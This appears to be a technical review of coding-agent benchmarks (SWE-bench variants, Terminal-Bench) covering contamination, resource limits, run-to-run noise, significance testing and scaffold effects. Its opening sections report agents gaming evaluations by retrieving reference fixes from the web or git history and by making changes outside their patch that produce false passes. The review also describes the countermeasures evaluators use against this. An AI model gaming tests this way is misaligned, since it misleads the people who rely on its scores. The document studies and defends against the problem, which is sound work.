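In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) searched the logs of their early runs, in which agents could reach the web, for tool calls that retrieved the original fix. DeepSeek and Qwen models retrieved it in 312 of 439 runs and then edited a file in 310 of those. Claude models retrieved it in 4 of 445 runs.

The DeepSeek and Qwen runs that retrieved the fix passed 96% of the time, compared with 71% for the runs that never used the network. The 25-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval, because the agents chose when to search and may have searched more often on hard tasks. Liu and Han discarded all these results. They had banned web access only through an instruction in the prompt, so they then enforced the ban by blocking the network.

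Rerunning the same model with the leak closed gives a better estimate of how much the leak raised its score. While preparing SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them. The other 114 account for about 16 percentage points on the 731-task benchmark, although a few may have failed by chance. The model could apparently solve two-thirds of the copied tasks without GitHub, so the number of copied solutions greatly overstates the leak's effect on the score.

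Dan and colleagues also cite a result from SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate corrected version of the same benchmark. When its developers blocked the leaks, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 of its failures became passes. If blocking had made no difference, a rerun should have produced about as many changes in each direction. The net loss of 171 passes would lower the model's score by about 23 percentage points if the run covered all 731 tasks.

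In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain at Cursor used a language model to review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 at its "max" effort setting on SWE-Bench Pro, without showing it which runs had passed. According to this review, the agent found the fix on the public web in 57% of runs and in the repository's history in 9%, and 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the fix. Removing the history and restricting the network lowered the score from 87.1% to 73.0%. The drop is about 100 tasks, or roughly a quarter of the number on which a successful run had retrieved the fix.

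Retrieval was much rarer in a later test by Dan and colleagues, who had by then removed the fixes from the repository history. With the network open, 32 of 642 Claude Opus 5 runs contacted sites that host code, and 25 of them downloaded the task's own repository. These agents had an opportunity to copy, but the counts don't show whether any did. NIST reports a still lower figure from CAISI for SWE-bench Verified, 0.1% of logs, but this is a lower bound and counts only runs that succeeded because of the contamination. The studies' figures therefore differ partly because they count different things.

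### How a leak changes a ranking

If every model gained the same number of points from a leak, all the scores would be too high but the ranking would stay the same. In practice the gains differ. Leaving chance aside, for each model

score with the leak = score without it + g

where g is the share of tasks that the model solves only because it retrieved the fix. When two models A and B face the same leak, A's lead is its lead without the leak plus g(A) − g(B). A model that often searches for fixes has a larger g, and so does one that would fail many tasks on its own. A model that already solves nearly everything has little left to gain.

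Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, measured this on SWE-Bench Pro. They ran 13 proprietary models in one scaffold with the internet switched off, five times per task. One set of runs used the public containers, which still held later commits, and the other used the same containers with those commits removed. These are six of the 13:

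| Model | Later commits available | Rank | Later commits removed | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 1 | 56.6% | 2 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 58.6% | 2 | 57.5% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.5% | 3 | 50.6% | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.6% | 5 | 53.7% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0% | 6 | 54.5% | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.7% | 8 | 50.0% | 11 |

Opus 4.6 leads Opus 4.5 by 2.9 points with the leak but trails by 3.1 points without it. The leak raised Opus 4.6's score by 6.9 points and Opus 4.5's by 0.9, a difference of 6.0 points that reverses their order. Both models had the same scaffold, tasks and containers, so using a common scaffold does not prevent this problem.

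The exact ranks are less certain, because each score has a 95% interval of about ±1.6 points and the models ranked seventh to eleventh after the clean-up are within about one point of each other. Gemini's half-point rise is probably also due to chance.

Gupta and colleagues also tested four open Qwen models. Qwen3-Coder Next fell from first to last among them, scoring 57.8% in the leaky containers and 43.4% in the cleaned ones. Its developer had published a score of 44.3%, so anyone who tested it in the leaky containers might have credited their own scaffold with a 13.5-point improvement. The paper's main results include this model among those that beat their published scores, but it no longer does so in the cleaned containers.

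A prompt instruction can increase the effect of leaked solutions on scores. When the researchers told agents to read a file's history before editing it, Qwen3.6 27B rose from 51.4% to 66.8%. With the default prompt and the later commits removed, it scored 49.7%. Reading the history first is sensible advice, but a scaffold that includes it could gain 15 points from leaked solutions. The researchers did not test the instruction with the later commits removed, so some of the gain may have come legitimately from older commits.

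Zheng and colleagues traced a similar leak to the software that built the containers for SWE-bench Multilingual. The software removed later commits from Python repositories but left them in the others. The researchers ran eight models in OpenClaw on 300 tasks before and after removing those commits. Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0. Each model ran only once per condition, so a loss of 2.0 points, or six tasks, could be due to chance. But none of the eight models scored higher after the commits were removed, which would be unlikely if the leak had no effect.

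Jain closed both leaks at once and compared 18 combinations of model and effort on SWE-bench Multilingual. Cursor's Composer 2.5 fell from ninth place to last, and Opus 4.6 at maximum effort rose from fifteenth to eighth. The apparent benefit of more reasoning effort also shrank. GPT-5.5 scored 2.5 points higher at "xhigh" than at "medium" effort in the standard set-up, but only 0.2 points higher in the strict one. Cursor has an interest in these comparisons, although the strict set-up lowered its own model's ranking.

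The gain from a leak also depends on the scaffold and prompt. On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.6 lost 6.9 points in Gupta and colleagues' test, which removed only the later commits, but less than one point in Jain's test, which also restricted the network. Jain also saw more attempts to retrieve fixes when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping. A reader therefore cannot correct a published score by subtracting the same model's gain in another test.

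### The locked protocol

Dan and colleagues designed a locked protocol to prevent retrieval while the agent works. The container has ordinary internet access during setup, but once the agent starts, it can reach only the model. The evaluator also switches off the web tools that some scaffolds offer, because these run on a company's servers, outside the container. The repository's history no longer contains the fix. The network opens again for grading because 32 tasks download software during their tests.

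Other evaluators block less. CAIS replaces the repository's history with a single commit and blocks five GitHub addresses. It warns that stronger models may find ways around its fixes, and that the official containers may still have the original leaks. A list of blocked sites is also hard to complete. In one run Jain reviewed, an agent found a copy of SWE-bench on another website, with the hidden tests and the reference fix. Jain's strict set-up allows access only to the model and a few package registries. This may still leave a gap, because CAISI saw agents obtain newer versions of the code through package managers.

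*Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes a simpler method for scaffolds that cannot disable history commands. The researchers search the log after each run and count a success as a failure if the agent used either of two Git commands. This also penalises an agent that only read old commits for background.

Removing later commits from a repository prevents most retrieval of solutions from its history. In *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of faults in distributed systems, removing them cut the share of GPT-5.4's attempts flagged for leakage from 28.3% to 1.1%. Working folder names had also contained the original issue numbers, which agents could search for.

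The second half of the locked protocol is to grade each patch in a fresh container. Dan and colleagues added this step because agents sometimes changed things outside their patch, mostly after failing to download software they needed. Those runs passed in the agent's own container but failed in the fresh one. Closing the network without this step could therefore replace false passes from leaked solutions with false passes that depend on changes outside the patch.

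If the two grades disagree, the researchers grade the patch twice more in fresh containers and use the majority result of the three. A fresh container cannot expose a fake component inside the patch, so they also audit the patches and search the logs for suspicious downloads and changes.

Blocking the network can make a comparison unfair if the evaluator does not prepare for it. OpenCode downloads its search program on first use, so two of its search tools fail offline. Liu and Han installed the program in advance. They also dropped eight SWE-bench Verified tasks whose tests call a public web service. Without these steps, some failures caused by the missing connection would have counted against the scaffold or the model.

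### Fixes remembered from training

A model can recall a fix from its training data even without internet access. OpenAI tested for this by having GPT-5 prompt three other models about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had access to the answers and could vary its prompts over 15 turns. Another model checked the strongest cases for prompts that gave too much away.

In one of those cases, the Django login task, GPT-5.2 was given the task's identifier and part of the issue's title, and it named the right file and method and produced the exact condition the maintainers had added. In another Django task, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the fix from the identifier alone.

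A model that can recite a fix when questioned does not necessarily use it when working on the task. But GPT-5.2 may have relied on memory in another Django task, where the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue did not clearly ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned the parameter and the version of Django that might have introduced it. This task was one of 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 had solved.

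In February 2026, OpenAI found fewer and milder cases on SWE-Bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. This is less reassuring for later models, which may have been trained on more of the material. Opus 5's 99.4% on SWE-Bench Pro V2 may therefore include some memorized fixes, even though the agent could not look any up.

Memorisation matters most in comparisons between models, because developers train on different data and stop collecting it at different times. It matters less when two scaffolds run the same model, because the memorised material is the same in both. Evaluators can estimate its effect with a closed-book test. *DistDebug-Bench* ran one by giving GPT-5.4 no repository, tools, history or internet. Evaluators can also use tasks that are not in the models' training data. OpenAI argues for privately written tasks, and Jain prefers benchmarks based on private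 code. However, outsiders cannot check private tasks for flaws like those in SWE-Bench Pro.

### The case for an open-network score

The locked protocol removes some of the research that real developers do, such as reading current documentation, searching for error messages and following links in bug reports. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* acknowledges that agents without web access may miss information behind the links and images in some issues, but considers the risk of leaked answers greater. Most customers will use a coding agent with internet access, and a closed test does not measure how quickly the agent finds the right page.

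Finding an existing fix can be the right thing to do. If a bug in a public library breaks a company's program, a good engineer checks whether the library's maintainers have already fixed it. A benchmark could reasonably reward an agent for doing the same, as long as its score is not presented as a measure of how well the agent can work out a fix itself.

An open-network score would be most informative on tasks with no published answer, such as bugs in private code, where web access could help only through documentation and other general information. On old public bugs, the difference between open-network and closed-network scores combines the effects of useful research and copied answers. Opus 4.8's 14-point loss in Jain's test may reflect both.

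Logs can help separate the two. According to NIST, CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, so it gave language models a list of known ways to cheat on each benchmark and asked them to score the transcripts. NIST also recommends publishing transcripts so that others can check them. This is especially useful for benchmarks that cannot run offline. For example, Gupta and colleagues left the internet on for Terminal-Bench 2 because its tasks need it.

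Publishing both scores is useful only if readers compare scores from the same set-up. In Jain's SWE-Bench Pro results, Opus 4.8 leads Composer 2.5 by 12.4 points in the standard set-up and by 19.0 in the strict one. But if one company published Composer's standard score of 74.7% and another published Opus 4.8's strict score of 73.0%, Composer would appear to be ahead.

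## Hardware, time limits and chance

Two runs can still differ when the network is closed. A container with too little memory can stop an agent halfway through a correct solution, and a slow machine can make it run out of time. Even on identical machines, the same system may solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. Averaging the results of repeated runs reduces the effect of chance but does not correct for inadequate hardware.

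### Six resource settings on Terminal-Bench 2.0

Software that runs containers usually has separate settings for the memory it reserves for a container and the limit at which it kills the container. If an evaluator gives both the same value, a brief spike in memory use while the agent installs a package can end the run. Too little processor power normally slows the run instead of ending it, so it matters mostly when there is a time limit.

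In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reported how much these settings can change a score. Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard, and container failures were stopping as many as 6% of tasks. Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processor power for each task. Anthropic's cluster enforced that amount as a strict limit, while the leaderboard's hosting provider let containers exceed it temporarily.

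Anthropic then ran the benchmark at six resource settings with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. It gives figures for three of them:

| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | about +2 points, within noise (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | +6 points (p < 0.01) |

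The main effect of raising resources to as much as three times the recommended amount was to prevent spurious failures. Errors fell by 3.7 points, but the success rate rose by less because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway.

Beyond that level, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6 points. Avoided crashes can therefore explain at most 1.6 points of the gain. Anthropic attributes the remaining 2 points or so to new strategies, since agents could now install large packages or run memory-intensive test suites.

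In one task, `bn-fit-modify`, the agent must fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some models start by installing several large data science packages, which exhausts a small container's memory before they write any code. Others write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library. A strict memory limit therefore favours models that use less memory, and could change how two models rank.

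The effect had the same direction for other Anthropic models but varied in size, so no fixed correction would make scores from different machines comparable. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 tasks ten times each, and five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points.

The 6-point gap is between extreme settings that careful evaluators would probably avoid. Anthropic recommends scepticism about leads of less than 3 points until both sides have documented and matched their settings, which is sensible for Terminal-Bench. The effect of memory on SWE-bench scores might justify a lower threshold there, but chance alone can move those scores by 3 points.

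### How Terminal-Bench set its limits

Anthropic advises benchmark developers to publish both a reserved amount of hardware resources and a higher limit for each task, set so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the recommended amount met this condition and removed almost two-thirds of the infrastructure errors.

The benchmark's developers found similar problems. The release notes for version 2.1 (Terminal-Bench, 2026) list eight of the 89 tasks as having too few resources for at least one valid approach to finish consistently. Most of the systems compared scored higher on the new version, and Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained the most, at 12.1%. But version 2.1 also repaired outdated dependencies and mismatched tests, so the gains do not measure the effect of resources alone.

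For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team adopted Anthropic's method. They ran the tasks with far more time, memory and processor power than usual, then chose settings that did not affect the final scores. Every task now has a time limit of eight hours, which frontier models rarely or never reach.

Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes reached the limit. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and it also exceeded the maximum length of a single response. Sonnet 5 might have scored higher if the team had enabled a setting that allows responses of up to 128,000 tokens.

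An eight-hour limit mostly stops speed from affecting the score, which helps when comparing models. But a system that needs seven hours for a task gets the same credit as one that needs ten minutes, so someone choosing a product also needs the running times.

### Runs that reach the time limit

A tighter time limit can lower a slow model's score by many points. According to the reference page *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, Claude Mythos Preview scored 82% with the standard time limits. Anthropic also reported 92.1% with four-hour limits, roughly four times the standard, and the fixes then available for version 2.1. The two changes together added about 10 points, but the scores do not show how much came from the extra time.

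The score also depends on how the evaluator treats unfinished work. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, stopped agents after 20 minutes and graded whatever patch existed. Of the 81 graded runs that reached the limit, 22 had a passing patch. Every timeout would have counted as a failure under an early design document for the study.

Counting timeouts as failures would have changed one of the study's main comparisons, in which Claude Opus 4.8 scored about the same in Anthropic's own scaffold and in deepagents, a scaffold that works with models from any vendor. In deepagents, 32 of 160 runs reached the time limit, and 11 of those passed. In Anthropic's scaffold, only one run reached it, and that run failed. With the same patches, the deepagents score would have dropped from 50.0% to about 43%, while the score in Anthropic's scaffold would have stayed at about 49%, giving Anthropic's scaffold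 a lead of almost 6 points instead of a near tie.

Both rules are defensible. Grading the patch from a run that reaches the limit measures whether the agent produced a correct fix in time, while counting the run as a failure measures whether it also finished on its own. No standard correction converts one score into the other, because the share of these runs that pass can differ between models. In Arjmandi's study, 4 of the 7 GPT-5.5 runs that reached the limit passed, compared with 2 of the 12 Gemini 3.5 Flash runs.

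More time does not always help much. Liu and Han tested Qwen3.8-27B in OpenCode on the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and 12 runs reached the time limit across two rounds. With a ten-hour limit, none did, but successes rose only from 31 to 32 out of 89.

Some runs never produce a result. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure problems. If a system solved 334 of those 477 tasks, its published score would be 70.0%. On all 500 tasks, its score could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how many of the missing 23 it would have solved.

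Missing runs may also differ from the rest. Arjmandi's experiment paused when it reached a spending limit, with 454 runs graded. At that point, the four leading systems scored about 5 points higher than they did at the end, probably because the slowest runs had not finished.

### Turn, token and cost caps

Evaluators often limit the number of turns, where a turn is one call to the model. Equal turns are not equal computation, because scaffolds send different amounts of text with each call. Liu and Han measured this with GLM-5.3-Flash on the same 45 hard tasks, with a cap of 300 turns in every scaffold:

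| | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt and tool definitions, in tokens | 16,581 | 829 | 7,025 |
| Average input per turn, in tokens | 75,286 | 45,897 | 35,039 |
| Average turns per task | 88.1 | 80.2 | 55.1 |
| Input per task, in millions of tokens | 6.6 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

The last row is the product of the two rows above it. The average turn in Claude Code had more than twice as much input as the average turn in OpenCode. The cap also applied only to the main conversation, so a scaffold that passed work to subagents could make extra model calls.

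A token cap is closer to a limit on computation, but a cap that one scaffold never reaches could stop another on many tasks. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev) reports up to a 40-fold difference between scaffolds in tokens per solved task, while pass rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points.

Evaluators also have to count tokens the same way for every agent. Most of the input in a long run is earlier text that the provider has cached. Some software includes cached text in its input count, and some reports it separately. Arjmandi's accounting added the cached tokens a second time for deepagents, so 1,000 input tokens could appear as 1,950. A token cap based on that count would have stopped deepagents after about half its allowance.

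The amount of work an agent can do under a cost cap depends on the vendor's prices. GLM-5.3-Flash's vendor charges 28.7% of the normal input price for cached text, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's vendor charges 3.3%. A price change can therefore alter the test. Cost is still a natural limit for a buyer with a fixed budget.

Many providers and scaffolds also limit the length of a single response. OpenCode cut off Qwen3.8-27B's responses at 32,000 tokens, sometimes in the middle of its reasoning, and did not prompt it to continue. This ended 34 of 447 runs on the rest of SWE-bench Verified, and 33 of those failed. Claude Code also had responses cut off in 52 runs, but it prompted the model to continue, and only one run ended because of a cutoff.

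With the limit raised to 131,000 tokens on 73 affected tasks, OpenCode succeeded in 99 of 146 attempts, up from 86. The increase is suggestive but not statistically significant (p = 0.076).

### Ten identical runs

An agent's score changes from run to run even when every setting is the same. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models in two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, at two temperature settings. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. They ran each of the 12 configurations ten times on all 500 tasks, for 60,000 task runs in total.

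The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. For example, Qwen3-32B in the R2E-Gym scaffold scored between 21.4% and 26.4% at its usual temperature. A developer who made a useless change to that system and reran it once could easily see a gain of 2 or 3 points.

Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. The model should then always pick the most likely token, but small rounding differences on the server can change which token is most likely. In one Django task, two runs of Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens. One run then searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

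The researchers also calculated how many runs each system needs. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of σ points, the number of runs per system needed to detect a true difference of δ points is approximately

n = 16 × (σ / δ)²

The median standard deviation between runs in the study was 1.5 points. At that level of variation, an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference at the 5% significance level requires nine runs per system. A 1-point difference requires 36 runs per system, and a 5-point difference requires two. These numbers account for variation between runs on the same 500 tasks, not for how well those tasks represent other programming work.

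The three models are weaker than current frontier models, and stronger systems may vary less. In Liu and Han's reruns of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 445 tasks, 6% to 8% of tasks changed outcome. Across all their models, the median was 13% on the 45 hard tasks. If tasks vary independently and two identical runs disagree on a share f of N tasks, the standard deviation of one run's score is

σ = √(f / 2N)

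σ is about 0.9 points when f is 7% across 445 tasks, and about 3.8 points when f is 13% across 45 tasks. Scores on a small set of hard tasks are therefore much noisier, even though people often choose such sets to separate strong models.

An agent's total score can stay steady even when many of the tasks it solves change from run to run. When Yang and colleagues ran SWE-agent six times on SWE-bench Lite in 2024, its scores stayed between 17.3% and 18.7%. Together, the six runs solved 32.7% of the tasks at least once, so different runs often solved different tasks.

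### A test based on the tasks where systems disagree

When two systems attempt the same tasks, McNemar's test compares them using only the discordant tasks, which one system solves and the other does not. Tasks that both solve or both fail give no evidence about which system is better. If the systems were equally good, each would be equally likely to solve any given discordant task.

The exact version of the test calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed. With n discordant tasks, of which the more successful system wins k, the probability is

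p = 2 × [C(n, k) + C(n, k + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

C(n, k) is again the number of ways to choose k items from n, and any result above 1 counts as 1. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if p is below 0.05.

Suppose that two systems disagree on 61 of 500 tasks. If one wins 31 and the other 30, the leader is ahead by one task, or 0.2 points. The test gives p = 1, so the result provides no evidence that either system is better. A more uneven split can provide such evidence:

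| Discordant tasks | Split | Gap on 500 tasks | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | 31–30 | 0.2 points | 1.00 |
| 61 | 38–23 | 3.0 points | 0.07 |
| 61 | 39–22 | 3.4 points | 0.04 |
| 20 | 15–5 | 2.0 points | 0.04 |

Whether a gap between two agents is statistically significant depends on both its size and the number of discordant tasks, meaning those that only one of the agents solved. With 61 discordant tasks, the leader needs a 39–22 split, a gap of 17 tasks or 3.4 points. With 20, a gap of 10 tasks is enough.

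Evaluators need to publish results for each task so that others can run this test. A reader who has only two total scores, both around 79%, must treat the runs as independent samples, and the scores must then differ by about 5 points for the difference to be significant.

The number of tasks also limits which differences the test can detect. Even if one system wins every task on which the two systems' results differ, there must be at least six such tasks for a significant result. Liu and Han calculated that with 45 tasks and a typical rate of disagreement, the test would detect a true 13-point difference only about half the time. With 447 tasks, it would detect a 5.2-point difference 80% of the time.

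A statistically significant result from one run can mislead. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 0.2 points in Liu and Han's first run on 445 tasks and by 3.4 points in the second. The 3.4-point gap was significant even after correcting for testing three pairs of scaffolds (p = 0.024). Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points, which was no longer significant after correction.

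McNemar's test does not identify the cause of a difference. If one system ran with three times as much memory as the other, a statistically significant lead could come from the extra memory.

### The SWE-bench top thirty

Liu and colleagues applied the exact test to neighbouring entries on the SWE-bench leaderboards. In the Verified top thirty, none of the 29 adjacent pairs differed significantly at the 5% level. The median pair was one task apart and had 61 discordant tasks, as in the example above. The smallest p-value was 0.545, so a much looser threshold would have given the same result.

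The two leading agents each solved 396 tasks, including 18 that the other failed. The top ten agents all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51, so only the other 164 tasks distinguished any of them.

Removing the other 336 tasks would make the leaderboard look more informative without helping to separate the systems. Liu and colleagues tried something similar by keeping only the 209 tasks on which at least two of the top twenty differed. The gap between first and thirtieth place grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but McNemar's test still could not separate any adjacent pair, because it already ignores tasks on which two systems agree.

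On the larger SWE-bench Test split, which has 2,294 tasks, 14 of 23 adjacent pairs were separable. The extra tasks helped, but the systems also differed much more in ability, with scores from 0.2% to 52.6% and a median gap of 42 tasks between neighbours. The result therefore does not show that making Verified four or five times larger would separate its leaders. Liu and colleagues estimate that separating a typical pair would take about 26,000 tasks of the same kind, at the rates of disagreement observed among the top entries.

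On the public Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, 24 of the 25 pairs of adjacent entries differ by no more than noise once the analysis treats the 89 tasks as a sample. Of all 325 possible pairs, about 23% are too close to tell apart. The leaderboard data include 52,104 runs, but repeated attempts at the same task tend to have similar outcomes, so treating every run as independent would make the confidence intervals about half as wide as they should be.

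### Why "not separable" does not mean "equal"

A test can fail to separate two systems because they are equally good or because there is too little data to detect the difference. The Verified top thirty includes real differences, even though no system can be separated from the one ranked next to it, because small differences between neighbours can add up over several places. Of the 435 possible pairs, 194 differ significantly without a correction for the number of tests, and 41 still do after a strict correction.

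To show that two systems are nearly equal, an evaluator has to decide how large a difference would matter and then check whether the data rule out differences that large. The evaluator can check this with a confidence interval, the range of differences compatible with the data. If 3 points is the smallest difference that matters, the whole interval should lie between −3 and +3.

When a comparison finds no significant difference, its interval shows how large a difference is still plausible. In one such comparison, of Claude Opus 4.8 in its two scaffolds, Arjmandi's 95% interval runs from −10.0 to +7.5 points, so either scaffold could be substantially better. In another, of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in Claude Code and OpenCode, Liu and Han's 90% interval on 445 tasks runs from −1.8 to +1.4 points. A buyer who cares only about differences of 3 points or more could treat those two scaffolds as equal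 for that model and those tasks, and choose between them on cost.

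## How far scores move when only the scaffold changes

Published estimates of the scaffold's effect on scores range from less than one point to almost 40. Most of the small estimates come from experiments with well-known coding scaffolds and strong recent models. The large ones mostly involve a weaker model, an unusual scaffold, or scores that different teams submitted at different times. The studies agree more closely that the best scaffold depends on the model and that scaffolds with nearly the same resolve rate can differ several-fold in cost.

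### Gaps of 10 to 30 points

The largest controlled comparison of scaffolds on GitHub issues is Claw-SWE-Bench. Zheng and colleagues ran three models in seven general-purpose scaffolds on 350 issues, three times each, for a total of 22,050 attempts. Every scaffold had the same task prompt, a one-hour limit per task and a full adapter that exported the agent's edits with Git. These are the average resolve rates:

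| Scaffold | GLM 5.1 | Qwen 3.6-flash | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent | 73.1% | 62.8% | 81.7% |
| OpenClaw | 71.2% | 60.9% | 79.8% |
| ZeroClaw | 69.7% | 58.3% | 76.1% |
| DeepSeek Harness | 69.1% | 56.8% | 76.5% |
| nanobot | 68.7% | 52.5% | 79.6% |
| GenericAgent, tuned by Meta-Harness | 65.7% | 45.1% | 74.9% |
| GenericAgent | 62.9% | 38.5% | 71.5% |

The best and worst scaffolds are 24.3 points apart with Qwen 3.6-flash and 10.2 points apart with each of the other two models. These gaps are too large to be due to chance. Bjarnason and colleagues found that single runs vary by a median of about 1.5 points. If that holds here, two averages of three runs should rarely differ by more than 2 or 3 points.

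Much of the gap, however, comes from one scaffold, GenericAgent, which is last with every model. The scaffold just above it is a tuned version of GenericAgent. Among the other five, the gaps shrink to 4.4 points with GLM 5.1, 10.3 with Qwen 3.6-flash and 5.6 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Choosing well among those five would still help, but much less than the headline gap implies.

Scaffold rankings also change with the model. nanobot scores 5.8 points lower than ZeroClaw with Qwen 3.6-flash but 3.5 points higher with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

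The range is even larger in the public SWE-bench Verified submissions that Liu and colleagues audited. Nine scaffolds running Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks, a range of 29.8 points. The range was 19.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4 in eight scaffolds and 15.6 points for GPT-4o in six. By comparison, the top thirty submissions overall are within 8.8 points of each other.

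Liu and colleagues then tested whether a scaffold's advantage depends on the model, using a difference-in-differences estimate. It takes the gap between two scaffolds s₁ and s₂ with one model, and subtracts the gap between the same scaffolds with another model:

[score(m₁, s₁) − score(m₁, s₂)] − [score(m₂, s₁) − score(m₂, s₂)]

Both scores in each bracket come from the same model, so that model's overall strength cancels. Subtracting the second bracket from the first also cancels the average difference between the scaffolds. In the formula from the first section, μ, α and β all cancel, leaving only the interaction terms γ and noise. If scaffold effects were the same for every model, the result would be zero apart from noise.

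The scaffold `epam-ai-run` solved 95 more tasks than SWE-agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but 51 more with Claude Sonnet 4, so the estimated interaction between scaffold and model is 95 − 51 = 44 tasks, or 8.8 points. To see whether the choice of tasks could have produced such a result, Liu and colleagues drew 500 tasks at random with replacement, recalculated the estimate, and repeated this 100,000 times. Six of the nine interactions they tested were significant after correction for the number of tests. In two of them, the order of the scaffolds reversed between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, once for `epam-ai-run` and Agentless (an interaction of 15.1 points) and once for `epam-ai-run` and AutoCodeRover (16.6 points).

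This procedure accounts for the choice of tasks but not for differences between submissions. The 95-task lead is the average for the three `epam-ai-run` submissions with Claude 3.5 Sonnet described earlier. Individually, they lead SWE-agent by 30, 109 and 146 tasks. The interaction would then be −21, +58 or +95 tasks, so its sign depends on which submission is used. The reversal between nanobot and ZeroClaw is smaller but more convincing, because Zheng and colleagues ran both scaffolds under the same conditions.

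Liu and colleagues also fitted a statistical model with separate effects for scaffolds and base models but no interaction between them. The scaffold effects spanned 37.6 points and the base-model effects 47.9. The statistical model explains 98.9% of the variation, but it uses 16 free parameters for only 20 scores, so it would fit closely even if the interactions were large.

### Gaps of a few points

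Dan and colleagues found much smaller gaps on SWE-Bench Pro V2. They ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds, with one counted attempt at each of the 642 tasks:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Spread in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 |

For GLM-5.3, the 95% interval for the score difference between scaffolds includes zero in all three pairs and excludes differences of more than 2.8 points. With Inkling, however, OpenCode solved 66 tasks that Pi did not, and Pi solved 18 that OpenCode did not, so the interval for OpenCode's lead is 4.7 to 10.2 points.

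In this experiment, the model explained 2.65% of the variance and the scaffold 0.29%, but these shares are hard to interpret because they describe individual pass-or-fail outcomes. In benchmark scores, they correspond to standard deviations of about 3.9 points between the models' averages and 1.3 points between the scaffolds' averages. By this measure, the model mattered about three times as much as the scaffold, although its share of the variance is nine times as large. Both standard deviations depend heavily on Inkling. Without it, the averages of the two remaining models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, are 0.9 points apart, and the three scaffold averages lie within 0.8 points of each other.

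Liu and Han covered more models and repeated some runs. They tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on the 45 hardest usable tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and four of those models on about 445 of the remaining tasks. The table gives the score differences on the larger set in points, with 90% intervals. A positive number means the first scaffold scored higher.

| Model | Claude Code minus mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code minus OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent minus OpenCode |
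|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −1.8 (−4.7 to +1.1) | +2.9 (−0.3 to +6.1) | +4.7 (+1.6 to +7.8) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −1.4 (−3.7 to +1.0) | +7.9 (+4.8 to +10.9) | +9.2 (+6.1 to +12.3) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | +1.6 (0.0 to +3.2) | −0.2 (−1.8 to +1.4) | −1.8 (−3.2 to −0.4) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) | +2.0 (+0.4 to +3.9) | +1.8 (+0.2 to +3.5) | −0.3 (−1.7 to +1.2) |

Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent are equivalent within 5 points for every model in the table, since the interval for each difference in score lies between −5 and +5. Averaged over the four models, the difference is 0.2 points, with an interval of −0.9 to +1.2. The scores are this close even though Claude Code has many tools and a long system prompt, while mini-SWE-agent has only a shell.

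OpenCode's relative performance varies more from model to model. It trails by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, but on the 45 hard tasks it leads mini-SWE-agent by 14.4 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (95% interval 4.4 to 25.6). Averaged over all seven models on the hard tasks, no two scaffolds differ by more than 1.5 points, and the intervals for these differences all include zero.

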